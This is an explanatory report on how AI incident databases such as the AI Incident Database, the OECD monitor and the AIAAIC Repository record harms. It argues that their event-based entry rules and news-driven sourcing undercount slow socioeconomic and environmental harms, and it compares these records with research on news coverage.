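# Socioeconomic and environmental harms of AI: why incident data miss them and what studies have found

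## How AI incident databases work and what they call socioeconomic and environmental harm

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system allegedly contributed to harm or nearly did. A typical record describes a robotaxi crash, a fraud with a cloned voice, or the arrest of the wrong person after a facial recognition match. Policymakers, researchers and companies consult these collections to learn how AI affects people. The collections contain far less about work becoming worse or losing value, wealth and control becoming more concentrated, or data centres straining power grids and polluting the air nearby. This could be because such harms are rare or because of how people build the records.

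The idea of keeping such records comes from aviation and computer security. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and research groups, launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020, and its launch post, *When AI Systems Fail*, explains the connection to these fields. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an incident, but it counts as an accident if it burns a crew member. Investigators write up both kinds so that other airlines and manufacturers can change their equipment or training before the same thing happens to them. Learning from recorded failures accounts for only part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, which the AI Incident Database attributes to decades of improvement in safety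 systems and training.

The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system (CVE) from computer security, a public list that by 2020 held more than 141,000 software flaws and exposures. Each has its own number, so anyone who runs the affected software can look up the flaw and fix it. The launch post gives a hypothetical example of the same use for AI. A social network about to release automatic translation could search the database, find the case of a man arrested because his "good morning" post was translated as "attack them", and decide to label machine translations clearly.

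Both models take a single event or flaw as their unit and rest on the assumption that somebody could have prevented it. They therefore suit a crash much better than a slow fall in wages.

### Three public collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit that exists for this purpose, now runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article and sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. A human editor decides whether the report describes a new event, adds to an existing record or falls outside the database's scope. The database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. It credits Atherton with 3,336 reports and the next named contributor with 417. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts total submissions at 5,866, so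 Atherton has contributed more than half.

What Atherton chooses to read therefore shapes the record. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) described how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to work backwards through local coverage. The 148 records that the database gained between May and July 2026 then included a cluster from Kosovo. He warned readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place.

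The AI Incident Database held a little over 300 incidents in late 2022, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports more than 750. In mid-November 2026 the newest record on the database's homepage was number 1828, though the true total is probably a little lower because editors retire duplicate numbers. This growth does not by itself show that AI has become more dangerous. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm.

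The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to select and classify news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes in the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then repeat both steps on the individual articles, and if most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label. Another model uses three articles, preferably from high-ranking outlets, to write a title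 and summary and assign a type of harm. It also checks whether the event matches one already in the collection.

The methodology page for the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the number of incidents and hazards it picks up at about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another. Recent growth fits the higher figure better. Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 entries earlier in 2026, and the monitor had about 18,935 by mid-November.

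That is about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but the two databases count different things. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so it can record a lawsuit or long feature that appears a month later as a new incident. It also includes general stories about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots in the United States had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

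The oldest of the three collections is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Charlie Pownall began it in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It has since become an open resource, independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The public can submit cases through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check them against the repository's criteria. People can report cases of demonstrable harm, and also cases where secrecy about a system fed a backlash. Because a controversy can qualify on its own, the repository's scope is wider than that of the AI Incident Database. beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, a blog repost of a description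 by Jeremy Singer-Vine, gives more than 1,000 entries, but that figure is old and the repository has probably grown since.

### Incident, issue and hazard

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The system must have played an important role in the chain of events but need not be the only or main cause. A clear example, with a known time, place and machine, is the crash of a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan. At 11:31 a.m. on 9 November 2026, the bus was on a passenger trial when it swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt.

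The OECD's definition is narrower in one respect, since it requires that harm has already happened. It covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal protections such as labour rights, and harm to "property, communities or the environment". The AI Incident Database also accepts environmental damage and financial loss as harms. Neither definition therefore excludes pollution or lost work. The obstacle to recording them is the requirement for an identifiable event, which the AI Incident Database applies strictly.

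The AI Incident Database uses the label "issue" for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because reports that did not qualify as incidents were accumulating in the review queue. At least nine of these concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors knew of no specific person whom the system had misidentified, so they could not record an incident. The system's existence arguably harmed the privacy of everyone who passed through, but human guards might have imposed much the same harms without it, in which case the harms would not have depended on the AI. Filing the reports as an issue kept them in the database without settling this question. Editors now also use the label for studies that report a pattern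 of harm without identifying particular events.

The OECD's nearest equivalent to an issue is the AI hazard, an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. In November 2026 the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, Andrea Nahles, warned that the country could lose around 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, while new jobs would appear in other sectors. The OECD's software labelled the story a hazard because the losses were a forecast. The two labels only partly overlap, because a hazard is by definition about future harm, while an issue may be a harm that is already under way but that nobody has tied to an event.

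### The MIT risk categories

Counting the incidents that concern jobs or the environment requires a way to classify them, and the most widely used scheme comes from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 descriptions of risk from 65 existing classifications and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Because the repository lists risks that people have written about rather than events, an entry is not evidence that the harm has occurred.

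The sixth domain covers socioeconomic and environmental harms. Four of its subdomains describe harms that people could in principle observe and measure:

- 6.1, power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits. Resources and control gather in the hands of those who own or can use powerful AI systems, and everybody else gets a small share of the gains.
- 6.2, increased inequality and decline in employment quality. AI widens social and economic gaps because it replaces jobs, makes the remaining jobs worse (in pay, security, pace, safety or autonomy), or leaves workers dependent on employers who can exploit them.
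- 6.3, economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. AI can turn out a substitute for art, music, writing or code, and the price of the human version, the demand for it or the esteem in which people hold it falls. Slattery and colleagues include here the worry that culture will grow more uniform.
- 6.6, environmental harm. This takes in the energy that data centres consume and the materials and carbon emissions behind AI hardware. The definition does not mention water or local air pollution, though cooling and powering a data centre can involve both.

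Subdomains 6.4 (competitive dynamics) and 6.5 (governance failure) mostly describe causes of harm, such as a race between developers or rules that lag behind the technology. The cases that follow do not cover these two subdomains.

Socioeconomic and environmental harm appears in 76% of the documents on AI risk that Slattery and colleagues reviewed. This is the highest share of any domain, just ahead of AI system safety and failures at 75%. If such harm is scarce in incident records, it is not because specialists lack interest in it.

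The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to apply the MIT categories to 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how Mylius's tool worked at the time. It sent each incident to Claude Sonnet twice. On the first pass, the model read the reports, summarised them, listed the harms and assigned a domain and a subdomain. On the second, it scored the severity of each harm. It received only the structured list for this step, because commentary in the news reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. The tool stored a short reason for every decision so that a person could trace mistakes.

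Two features of this design affect how slow economic harms are recorded. First, the severity scale has ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy, but none for worse working conditions or concentrated power. Second, each incident seems to get only one domain, judging by the totals on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants could reasonably go under discrimination or under inequality at work, but if the model classifies it as discrimination, it isn't counted in the sixth domain.

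Nobody knows how often the model picks the wrong subdomain. From spot-checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents might have severity scores one or two points away from what a human would give, but he offered no such figure for the subdomain labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study and advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

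### Slow harm and attribution

A slow harm builds up gradually across many people or places, with no single event to mark it. For example, if a factory pollutes a town's air for twenty years, more children develop asthma and some residents die earlier than they would have. The pollution may kill many more people than an explosion at the factory would, but an explosion has a date, a list of the injured, a ruined building and reporters at the scene the same day. The literary scholar Rob Nixon called the environmental version of slow harm "slow violence" in a 2011 book.

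A second difficulty with the dirty air is attribution, which means deciding how much of a measured change one cause produced. Some of the sick residents smoked and others lived beside a main road, so a doctor usually cannot tell whether a given patient would have fallen ill anyway. An epidemiologist may still be able to compare the town with similar towns that have no factory and estimate how many extra cases the factory caused. But an incident database works case by case, and good evidence about a population can be nearly useless for any one person.

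Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm and recognise AI as its source, a record must exist, that record must reach someone who will report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. The losses multiply, so if half of all cases got through each filter (an invented figure, for illustration), one in 64 would reach the database. Sudden and dramatic harm to an English-speaking person with the means to complain is far more likely to be recorded. As an example of the opposite extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone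 having identified the pattern.

A slow harm can also enter a database without anyone checking whether AI caused it. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded an incident based on the airline Qantas's decision to cut 850 corporate jobs in Australia and outsource roles to the consulting firm Accenture in India, as part of a plan to modernise its technology and bring in AI. The software-generated explanation for the label was that the use of AI had "directly led to a violation of labor rights". However, the cuts had not yet happened, and lower wages in India are an obvious alternative explanation for them. Nobody can determine how many of the 850 cuts are due to AI without knowing how many of the jobs Qantas would have moved abroad anyway, and the news coverage used for the label did not establish that.

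## Why slow harms fail the AI Incident Database's entry test

The OECD's software accepted the Qantas job cuts because news reports mentioned AI. Editors at the AI Incident Database work from a stricter written test, and most slow harms fail it at the first step. Atherton and McGregor set out the current version in October 2026. Before creating an incident record, an editor has to answer yes to five questions:

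1. *Is there a specific event?* The editor must be able to point to one occurrence or a traceable series of them. A general risk, a trend or a criticism of a product is not enough.
2. *Is an AI system identifiable?* Nobody needs to know the exact model, but the source has to establish that an AI capability, or a workflow that depends on one, played a part.
3. *Did the AI system help cause the event?* It doesn't count if AI is merely the industry in which the event happened, or the purpose for which somebody collected data.
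4. *Was there harm or a near miss?* A person, a property interest, an institution or a social system must have suffered something worse than ordinary inconvenience, or come close to it.
5. *Is the evidence adequate?* At least one source must support the essential facts, and the editor must be able to describe any uncertainty without speculating.

Editors judge causation with a but-for test. They consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". If so, the event is not an AI incident.

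The database classifies studies of a general pattern as issues. It does the same with statistical disparities, such as evidence that a pricing system charges one group more, until someone can point to actual transactions or decisions. Users can search for issues, but issues get no incident number, so they aren't included in the counts of incidents by risk type.

The emphasis on events is deliberate. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues called their own definition of an incident "eventy". For example, an article warning that deepfakes create new risks for online relationships did not qualify because it described no specific case.

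Editors used to be less strict about harm to society at large. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, whose authors include Atherton and McGregor, describes a policy in 2024 of recording such harms as incidents, even though they were perhaps the hardest to analyse. One example was the allegation that YouTube's recommendation system showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election result. It was unclear whether any viewer had been directly harmed. Under the 2026 rules, a similar study would probably be recorded as an issue, unless an editor decided that the system's deployment was itself a bounded episode. Editors may depart from the rules when applying them strictly would make a record less accurate.

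A slow harm can still pass the entry test. The database includes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the state wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of their children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the decisions or when the harm ended, but the families were identifiable and there were official decisions about each of them. Editors can date an episode like this from the first documented harm.

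### Five slow harms put through the test

The table applies the five questions to simplified versions of harms that people commonly attribute to AI. The classifications are one interpretation of the written rules, and an editor might decide differently.

| Slow harm | First question it fails | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI data centre runs a gas turbine without a permit | Causal role | Outside scope, or an incident on a looser reading |
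| Power bills rise across a region | Specific event | Issue |
| Employers hire fewer junior staff | Specific event | Issue |
| Translators' rates fall | Specific event | Issue |
| One firm holds a large share of the world's AI chips | Specific event | Probably outside scope |

The turbine comes closest to passing the test. It has an operator, an address and a start date, and the data centre may exist mainly to run one named chatbot. Environmental damage also counts as harm. The 2026 guide includes "environmental quality" among the interests that an incident can injure, so it was evidently written with some cases of this kind in mind.

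The turbine is hard to classify because AI's causal role is unclear. Nobody would have installed it without the demand for AI computing, but the exhaust does not come from anything the chatbot did or failed to do. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to classify an event as an AI incident merely because an AI company is involved, and on that reading this is an ordinary pollution violation by a company that happens to develop AI. An editor who wanted to include it could argue that the guide's definition of an AI system covers mechanical components and organisational workflows, and that the machinery powering the chips is part of the same system. Both readings are defensible, and the turbines that the AI developer xAI has used in Memphis and Southaven raise the same problem.

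Regional power bills have no such starting point. Suppose that data centres add $5 a month (an invented figure) to the bills of a million households. Together the households would pay an extra $60 million a year, but the loss would have no single date, and for any one household the extra $5 might count as ordinary inconvenience. A regulator's decision to approve a new tariff would supply a date. The editor would still have to name an AI system, and the data centres on a grid may run hundreds of them alongside ordinary web hosting and storage.

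With junior hiring, the people harmed are those whom employers would otherwise have hired, and nobody knows who they are. The guide covers AI in recruitment. If screening software rejects a group of applicants, that is an incident, because identifiable people have received a consequential decision. But if a firm finds that it needs three juniors instead of ten, it advertises seven fewer posts, and no applicant receives a decision about the other seven. The harm would be easier to record if the firm announced that it was closing its graduate scheme because a coding assistant now did the work. The editor would then have an event and a system, and the decision would depend on whether the firm would have closed the scheme anyway.

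Translators' losses can fail either of two questions, depending on how they are reported. Suppose an agency tells a translator that from next month she will correct machine translations at half her old rate. This is a specific event with an identifiable system and a financial loss, so it could pass the first four questions. But the terms are in a private email, so editors have no source to cite unless she goes public. A survey of a thousand translators would give them a source, but they would file it as an issue because it would report a pattern rather than a case.

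The chip share is an ongoing condition, so it also fails the event question. Citing a dated event, such as the firm's refusal to supply a rival, would not help much, because a chip is hardware that AI runs on, and a large market share may not harm anyone until prices rise or somebody loses access. The chip share may not even qualify as an issue, because the guide defines an issue as an alleged harm "by an AI system".

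Four of the five therefore fail because they are not events. Dropping that requirement would not be enough to admit them, because the but-for test works badly when AI causes only part of a trend. Suppose that employers in a region hire 100 fewer juniors than the year before, and a good study attributes 30 of the lost jobs to AI and 70 to high interest rates (again, invented figures). Nobody can tell which 30 were lost to AI, so for each of the 100 people who missed out, there is a 30% chance that AI made the difference. An editor would have to conclude in each case that the harm would probably have happened anyway, and the database would record none of the 30 losses. If the study had attributed 60 losses to AI, an editor applying the same test would admit all 100, which is 40 too many.

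If a crash needed both a software error and an inattentive driver, the software passes the but-for test. In the hiring example, however, AI fully caused some of the losses and had nothing to do with the others, and the test has no way to record that.

### How many incidents concern work, wealth or the environment

Counts based on the AI Incident Database are about as low as one would expect from these rules. An earlier version of the MIT tracker covered incidents from 2015 to 2025. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Timeline* shows no more than three incidents in any year in the sixth domain, socioeconomic and environmental harms. On the repository's *Harm Severity* page, only one incident scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

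The AI Incident Database's page on the MIT categories covers 988 classified incidents. Malicious use accounts for 283 of them, system failures for 261, discrimination and toxic content for 219, misinformation for 109, and privacy and security for 76. These five domains total 948 incidents, which leaves at most 40 (4%) for the other two. One of those two covers problems in how people use AI, such as overreliance on a chatbot, so there are probably well under 40 socioeconomic and environmental incidents.

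The 988 incidents are only part of the database. A new language-model system built by Arcola AI processed the MIT tracker's current set of 1,600. Among its findings from this larger set, the MIT AI Risk Repository highlights a rising share of fraud and a surge in incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images, which now make up around half of the total. The highlighted findings include no figure for the sixth domain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tags 51% of incidents as intentionally caused, compared with 42% of the older 988. A deliberate fraud usually has a culprit, a victim and a date, so it easily passes the event question.

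The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared the model with human experts on ten incidents. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common domains, so it probably included only one socioeconomic or environmental case.

### A larger corpus with a higher count

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found many more such incidents. They pooled the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor and merged duplicate records, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. To compare incidents with what companies tell investors, they report most results for the 1,901 incidents they could match to companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which are mostly listed firms.

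At least 158 of the 1,901 matched incidents (8%) fall under three of the MIT subdomains: 40 under power centralisation, 68 under inequality and employment quality, and 50 under the devaluation of human effort. That is an average of about 15 a year, compared with a maximum of three a year in the MIT tracker.

The true total is higher, because the 68 and the 50 include only incidents whose type of risk the company had not disclosed beforehand. Other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate of it. In 14 of the 68 employment incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk later, which leaves 54 in which it never did. Those 54 are between 55% and 64% of all employment incidents, so the total for employment is roughly 84 to 98. For devaluation, the 33 incidents whose type of risk was never disclosed are 30% to 42% of the total, which is therefore about 79 to 110. With the 40 incidents on power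 centralisation, the three subdomains have between 200 and 250 incidents, or 11% to 13% of the matched sample.

At least three differences could explain the gap between this and the AI Incident Database's 4%.

Both projects used language models and the same 24 subdomains, but their definitions differed. MIT defines subdomain 6.2 as inequality caused by "widespread use of AI", so a model that applies this literally might not use the label for a case involving one employer. Allmendinger and colleagues told their model to use it for job losses, worse working conditions, surveillance of workers or widened inequality. They also extended subdomain 6.3 to creative or skilled work that somebody has "appropriated", so a writer's complaint that a developer copied her books to train a model can count as devaluation, whether or not her income fell.

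On a sample of 100 incidents, their model agreed closely with a human coder, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model followed the instructions, but it does not show whether a broad or a narrow definition is right.

Even the broad definition misses some harm to workers, because each incident again gets only one risk type. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Allmendinger and colleagues classify the incident as a lack of robustness rather than a decline in employment quality.

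The sources also differ. About two thirds of the 9,001 incidents come only from the OECD's monitor. A language model screened these, keeping those in which harm had occurred and an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" was part of the reason. The word "development" allows for harms that arise while a company is building a system, before the system itself has affected anyone. The coding instructions also explain how to classify harm from a data centre's hardware, a kind of case that the AI Incident Database's causal question would often exclude.

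Finally, the matched incidents are an unusual sample. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of them. Some of these companies employ very large numbers of people, and others control markets that publishers and advertisers depend on, so disputes about work and market power are likely to involve them. Anonymous scammers do not register with the SEC, and malicious use makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones.

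The missing scams explain only part of the gap. Excluding malicious use from both sets raises the maximum for the AI Incident Database from 4% to just under 6%, and the minimum for the matched sample from 8% to 9%. The remaining difference must come from the definitions, the sources and the other peculiarities of the sample, but their effects can't be separated using the published figures.

The 11% to 13% estimate also cannot be applied to all 9,001 incidents. The only firm minimum for the full corpus is the 158 confirmed cases, or just under 2%. The real share is probably higher, since the matched sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

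Socioeconomic harms are nearly absent from the AI Incident Database as classified under the MIT categories, but they are a visible minority in public incident records in general. Allmendinger and colleagues also recorded where each harm first arose, and 315 of the matched incidents, about one in six, arose in wider systems such as labour markets, institutions, the information environment or nature. Incidents did not need an exact starting date to get into the corpus, and the records showed when the harm began for only 4,276 of the 9,001.

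Environmental harm still looks scarce in the corpus, which contains 32 incidents that harmed living things other than people, such as animals or ecosystems. This is not a full count of environmental incidents, because pollution that makes people nearby ill would count as harm to people.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in incidents involving children. They took 1,331 such incidents from the same three databases and coded each for its effect on the individual child and on society. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, about a third. Only two had an environmental effect, and none involved market distortion, air pollution, or shortages of energy or water. They concluded that the incident method favours "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events", and they expect it to undercount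 harms that accumulate in private, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot.

That conclusion is plausible, but Jiao and colleagues inferred it from how incidents become public. They did not check their counts against other data, such as a survey of how many children depend on chatbots. The study did include some slow harm, as 79 incidents concerned addiction or compulsive use. The zeros for pollution and shortages are weaker evidence than they seem, because an incident could enter the study only if AI generated or recommended something, made an automated decision, or interacted with someone. A data centre that polluted the air around a school would not have qualified, however many children it affected.

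### Whether an event log should hold trends

The editors have good reason to exclude trends, because the database exists to help prevent repeats. McGregor and colleagues hoped that developers would eventually use collections of harmful examples in their safety tests. An engineer may learn from a crash report that the software misread a stop sign, but a finding that junior hiring fell by a few per cent doesn't identify a fault to repair.

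Mixing the two kinds of record would also make the counts harder to interpret. A study of a million workers would count as one incident, the same as a single crash, and it is unclear whether next year's study of the same workers should be a new incident or an update. Editors would also have to judge whether economic studies were sound, which takes different skills from establishing that a bus hit a wall. In aviation, bodies other than accident investigators measure noise and carbon emissions, and people don't treat crash reports as evidence that planes are quiet.

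This is a convincing argument for keeping a regional hiring trend out of an incident database. It is much weaker for the unpermitted turbine, which has a date, an operator and a decision that somebody could have made differently. Other companies could learn from the turbine case just as they learn from a crash. The database's purpose therefore gives the editors no reason to exclude it, and they could do so only by taking a narrow view of what an AI system causes.

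The defence also works only if people do not treat the database as a survey of all the harm that AI does. Atherton and McGregor describe it as a selective archive, note that harms "unfolding as ordinary administration" may be underrepresented, and warn that a lack of records does not show that a sector has no incidents. But the MIT project titles its classification of the same incidents *How is AI harming us?* Although the project warns elsewhere about sampling bias, a reader who takes the title literally could easily conclude that AI mostly harms people through deepfakes and fraud, and hardly at all through their jobs or their electricity supply.

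That conclusion might be partly right. Low counts could reflect little harm as well as poor recording, and for a harm that appears only as a trend, the database offers no way to tell the two apart. If the rules exclude every study of junior hiring, the incident count for junior hiring will be close to zero whether AI has eliminated a hundred jobs or a million.

Events connected with a trend are more informative, because they can pass the test. If AI were making work much worse on a large scale, we would expect a steady supply of wrongful dismissals by software, injuries under automated quotas and lawsuits over pay, each with a date and a claimant. The AI Incident Database has few incidents classified this way. This is only weak evidence that the harm up to 2025 was modest, because Allmendinger and colleagues found considerably more such cases once they used broader definitions and added other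 sources.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of the amount of harm. Counting incidents gives a hijacked Instagram account the same weight as the Dutch benefits scandal, which split up families and brought down a government. A category with 4% of the incidents could account for much more or much less than 4% of the harm.

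## Which AI harms the news reports

Even editors who want to include every slow harm can record only those that somebody, usually a journalist, has written about. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 9,705 incident entries from the three main collections: 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. Each entry was represented by a single news article. The paper calls these incidents "media-visible", which excludes failures that companies find and fix privately.

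The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the reports collected by the OECD's own monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the total over time. Some themes have gained share, some have lost it, and others have risen and then fallen. Attention has shifted among themes such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, according to the abstract, which does not mention jobs or the environment. This hints that neither was behind the main shifts, but it is weak evidence about how much coverage they received.

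A theme's share of coverage can mislead when total coverage is growing. Suppose the monitor adds 20 privacy stories among 100 entries in one month, and 30 among 300 in the same month a year later (invented figures). Privacy coverage has grown by 50%, but its share has fallen from 20% to 10%. Similarly, a surge of stories about deepfakes could shrink every other theme's share, even if reporters wrote as much as before about jobs and pollution.

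The monitor's total has grown quickly. Surfshark's *AI impact on workers* (2025), an analysis by a company that sells privacy software, counted more than 3,200 incidents and hazards in the monitor for the first nine months of 2025, or about 360 a month. The monthly number rose by 30% between June and September. The OECD reported a total of about 13,664 in late February 2026 and about 19,660 by early December, an average gain of roughly 650 a month. Some of the additions may be old stories, because the OECD has been using its current method to reclassify entries from before November 2024, when it used earlier software.

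Reporters are writing more about AI of every kind, and the OECD notes on the monitor's homepage that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The growth in reported incidents therefore need not mean that journalists have become more interested in harm.

The 14 themes probably miss some relevant coverage, because the OECD's software starts from stories with AI-related tags. A local report that electricity bills have risen since a data centre opened might not get such a tag if the reporter hardly mentions AI.

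### Why newsrooms favour events

In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed an explanation of how foreign events become news, and journalism scholars still use it. They argued that an event is easier to report if it unfolds between one edition of a newspaper and the next. A murder usually does, but a dam takes much longer to build, so newspapers report it on the day it opens. Galtung and Ruge also expected newspapers to prefer events that have a clear meaning and involve people whom readers could hold responsible.

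Natural disasters allow a better test than AI does, because researchers can compare news coverage with a separate count of deaths. In 2007, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg compared the two for about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002, using coverage on American television networks. They estimated that for every person killed by a volcano, roughly 40,000 people would have to die in a food shortage for it to have the same chance of coverage. Eruptions are faster than food shortages, but they also make better television, so speed is not the only difference. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the amount of coverage can be an extremely poor guide to the amount of harm.

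Climate change gets a lot of coverage, but much of it is tied to events on specific dates. Researchers at the University of Colorado who track newspapers around the world found that coverage peaked in December 2009, during the United Nations summit in Copenhagen. It fell sharply the next year, although greenhouse gases kept accumulating in the atmosphere.

Reporters also have practical reasons to prefer events. A court filing gives them a date, named parties and a document to quote, and in many countries the law protects fair reports of what the filing alleges. To show that AI has lowered translators' pay, a reporter would need to find figures for several years, persuade translators to share their invoices, and rule out other explanations. That could take weeks, and an editor can put the story off because it would still be true a month later.

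Coverage of AI and work seems to follow this pattern. Surfshark ranked the monitor's 2025 cases of economic harm to workers by the number of articles about each. The first, with 471 articles, was a lawsuit in which authors alleged that the AI developer Anthropic had trained its models on millions of pirated books. The second, with 431, was a silent album that more than 1,000 musicians released to protest planned changes to British copyright law. The third, with 343, was Amazon's announcement that it expected to cut its corporate workforce as AI took over some tasks.

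All three stories concern slow changes in the value or amount of human work, but each made the news because of an event on a particular day. Only the lawsuit alleged that a harm had already occurred. The musicians were objecting to a proposal, and Amazon was describing a plan.

### The share of coverage that concerns jobs and the environment

Economic effects are among the AI harms that the news reports most often, so newsrooms do not simply ignore slow harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the 12,385 articles that reported negative effects and to sort those effects into the seven MIT domains. On a sample of 300 effects, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 against human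 coders on a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong labels.

The table gives the percentage of these articles that mentioned each of the two leading kinds of risk.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
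| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

News articles in South Africa and the United States mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm more often than any other kind of AI risk, and in Britain it was a close second. In the AI Incident Database, at most 4% of classified incidents fall in the same MIT domain. The news and database percentages are not quite comparable, because an article can mention several kinds of risk while each incident gets only one domain. Dividing the American percentage by the sum of the percentages for all seven domains adjusts for this and gives roughly 25%, which is still about six times the database's maximum.

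The domain includes both jobs and pollution, but a second study found that news articles mentioned economic risks far more often than environmental ones. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI over the same period. "Societal risks" appeared in 50.6% of them, but this category includes election manipulation and other deception. Economic risks appeared in about 25.3%. Environmental risks, which covered energy, water, carbon emissions and mining for hardware, appeared in 1.86%, or about 300 articles.

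These figures are less reliable than those from the six countries. GPT-4o scored only 0.60 on the accuracy measure here, and it put 14.6% of a test sample into a clearly wrong category. The two studies also share a source, a period and a language, so their articles probably overlap heavily and neither study independently confirms the other. Still, with errors of that size, it is very unlikely that a topic measured at a quarter is actually rare or that one measured at 2% is actually common.

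The finding that environmental harms make up less than 2% of the coverage of AI's harms is probably out of date. Both studies' samples end in October 2024, and by November 2026 American communities were voting on dozens of local measures about data centres.

Coverage of socioeconomic and environmental risks differed somewhat with an outlet's political leaning. Among the 7,893 American articles in the six-country study, outlets that a media-rating site classed as right-leaning mentioned these risks in 25.7% of their articles. The other groups ranged from 35.1% to 40.2%, with centre-right outlets the highest, so the share did not rise steadily from right to left. The right-leaning group was small, at around 460 articles.

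Right-leaning outlets gave more space to malicious use (43.1%) and to discrimination and toxicity (36.1%). Allaham and colleagues found that many of these stories alleged that AI companies or the government were using AI to suppress conservative opinion. Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned environmental risks in 0.7% of articles, versus 2.4% for left-leaning outlets.

### Many stories about jobs, few recorded cases

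A news story can discuss AI and jobs without describing a case that an incident editor could log. For example, it may report a columnist's prediction of mass unemployment or a minister's promise of retraining, but no actual losses. Allaham and colleagues counted such stories together with reports of actual losses, and one of their examples of an economic risk is that AI could "potentially" take over jobs. Their 25.3% therefore measures how often the topic comes up. The share of documented harm must be smaller, but they did not estimate it.

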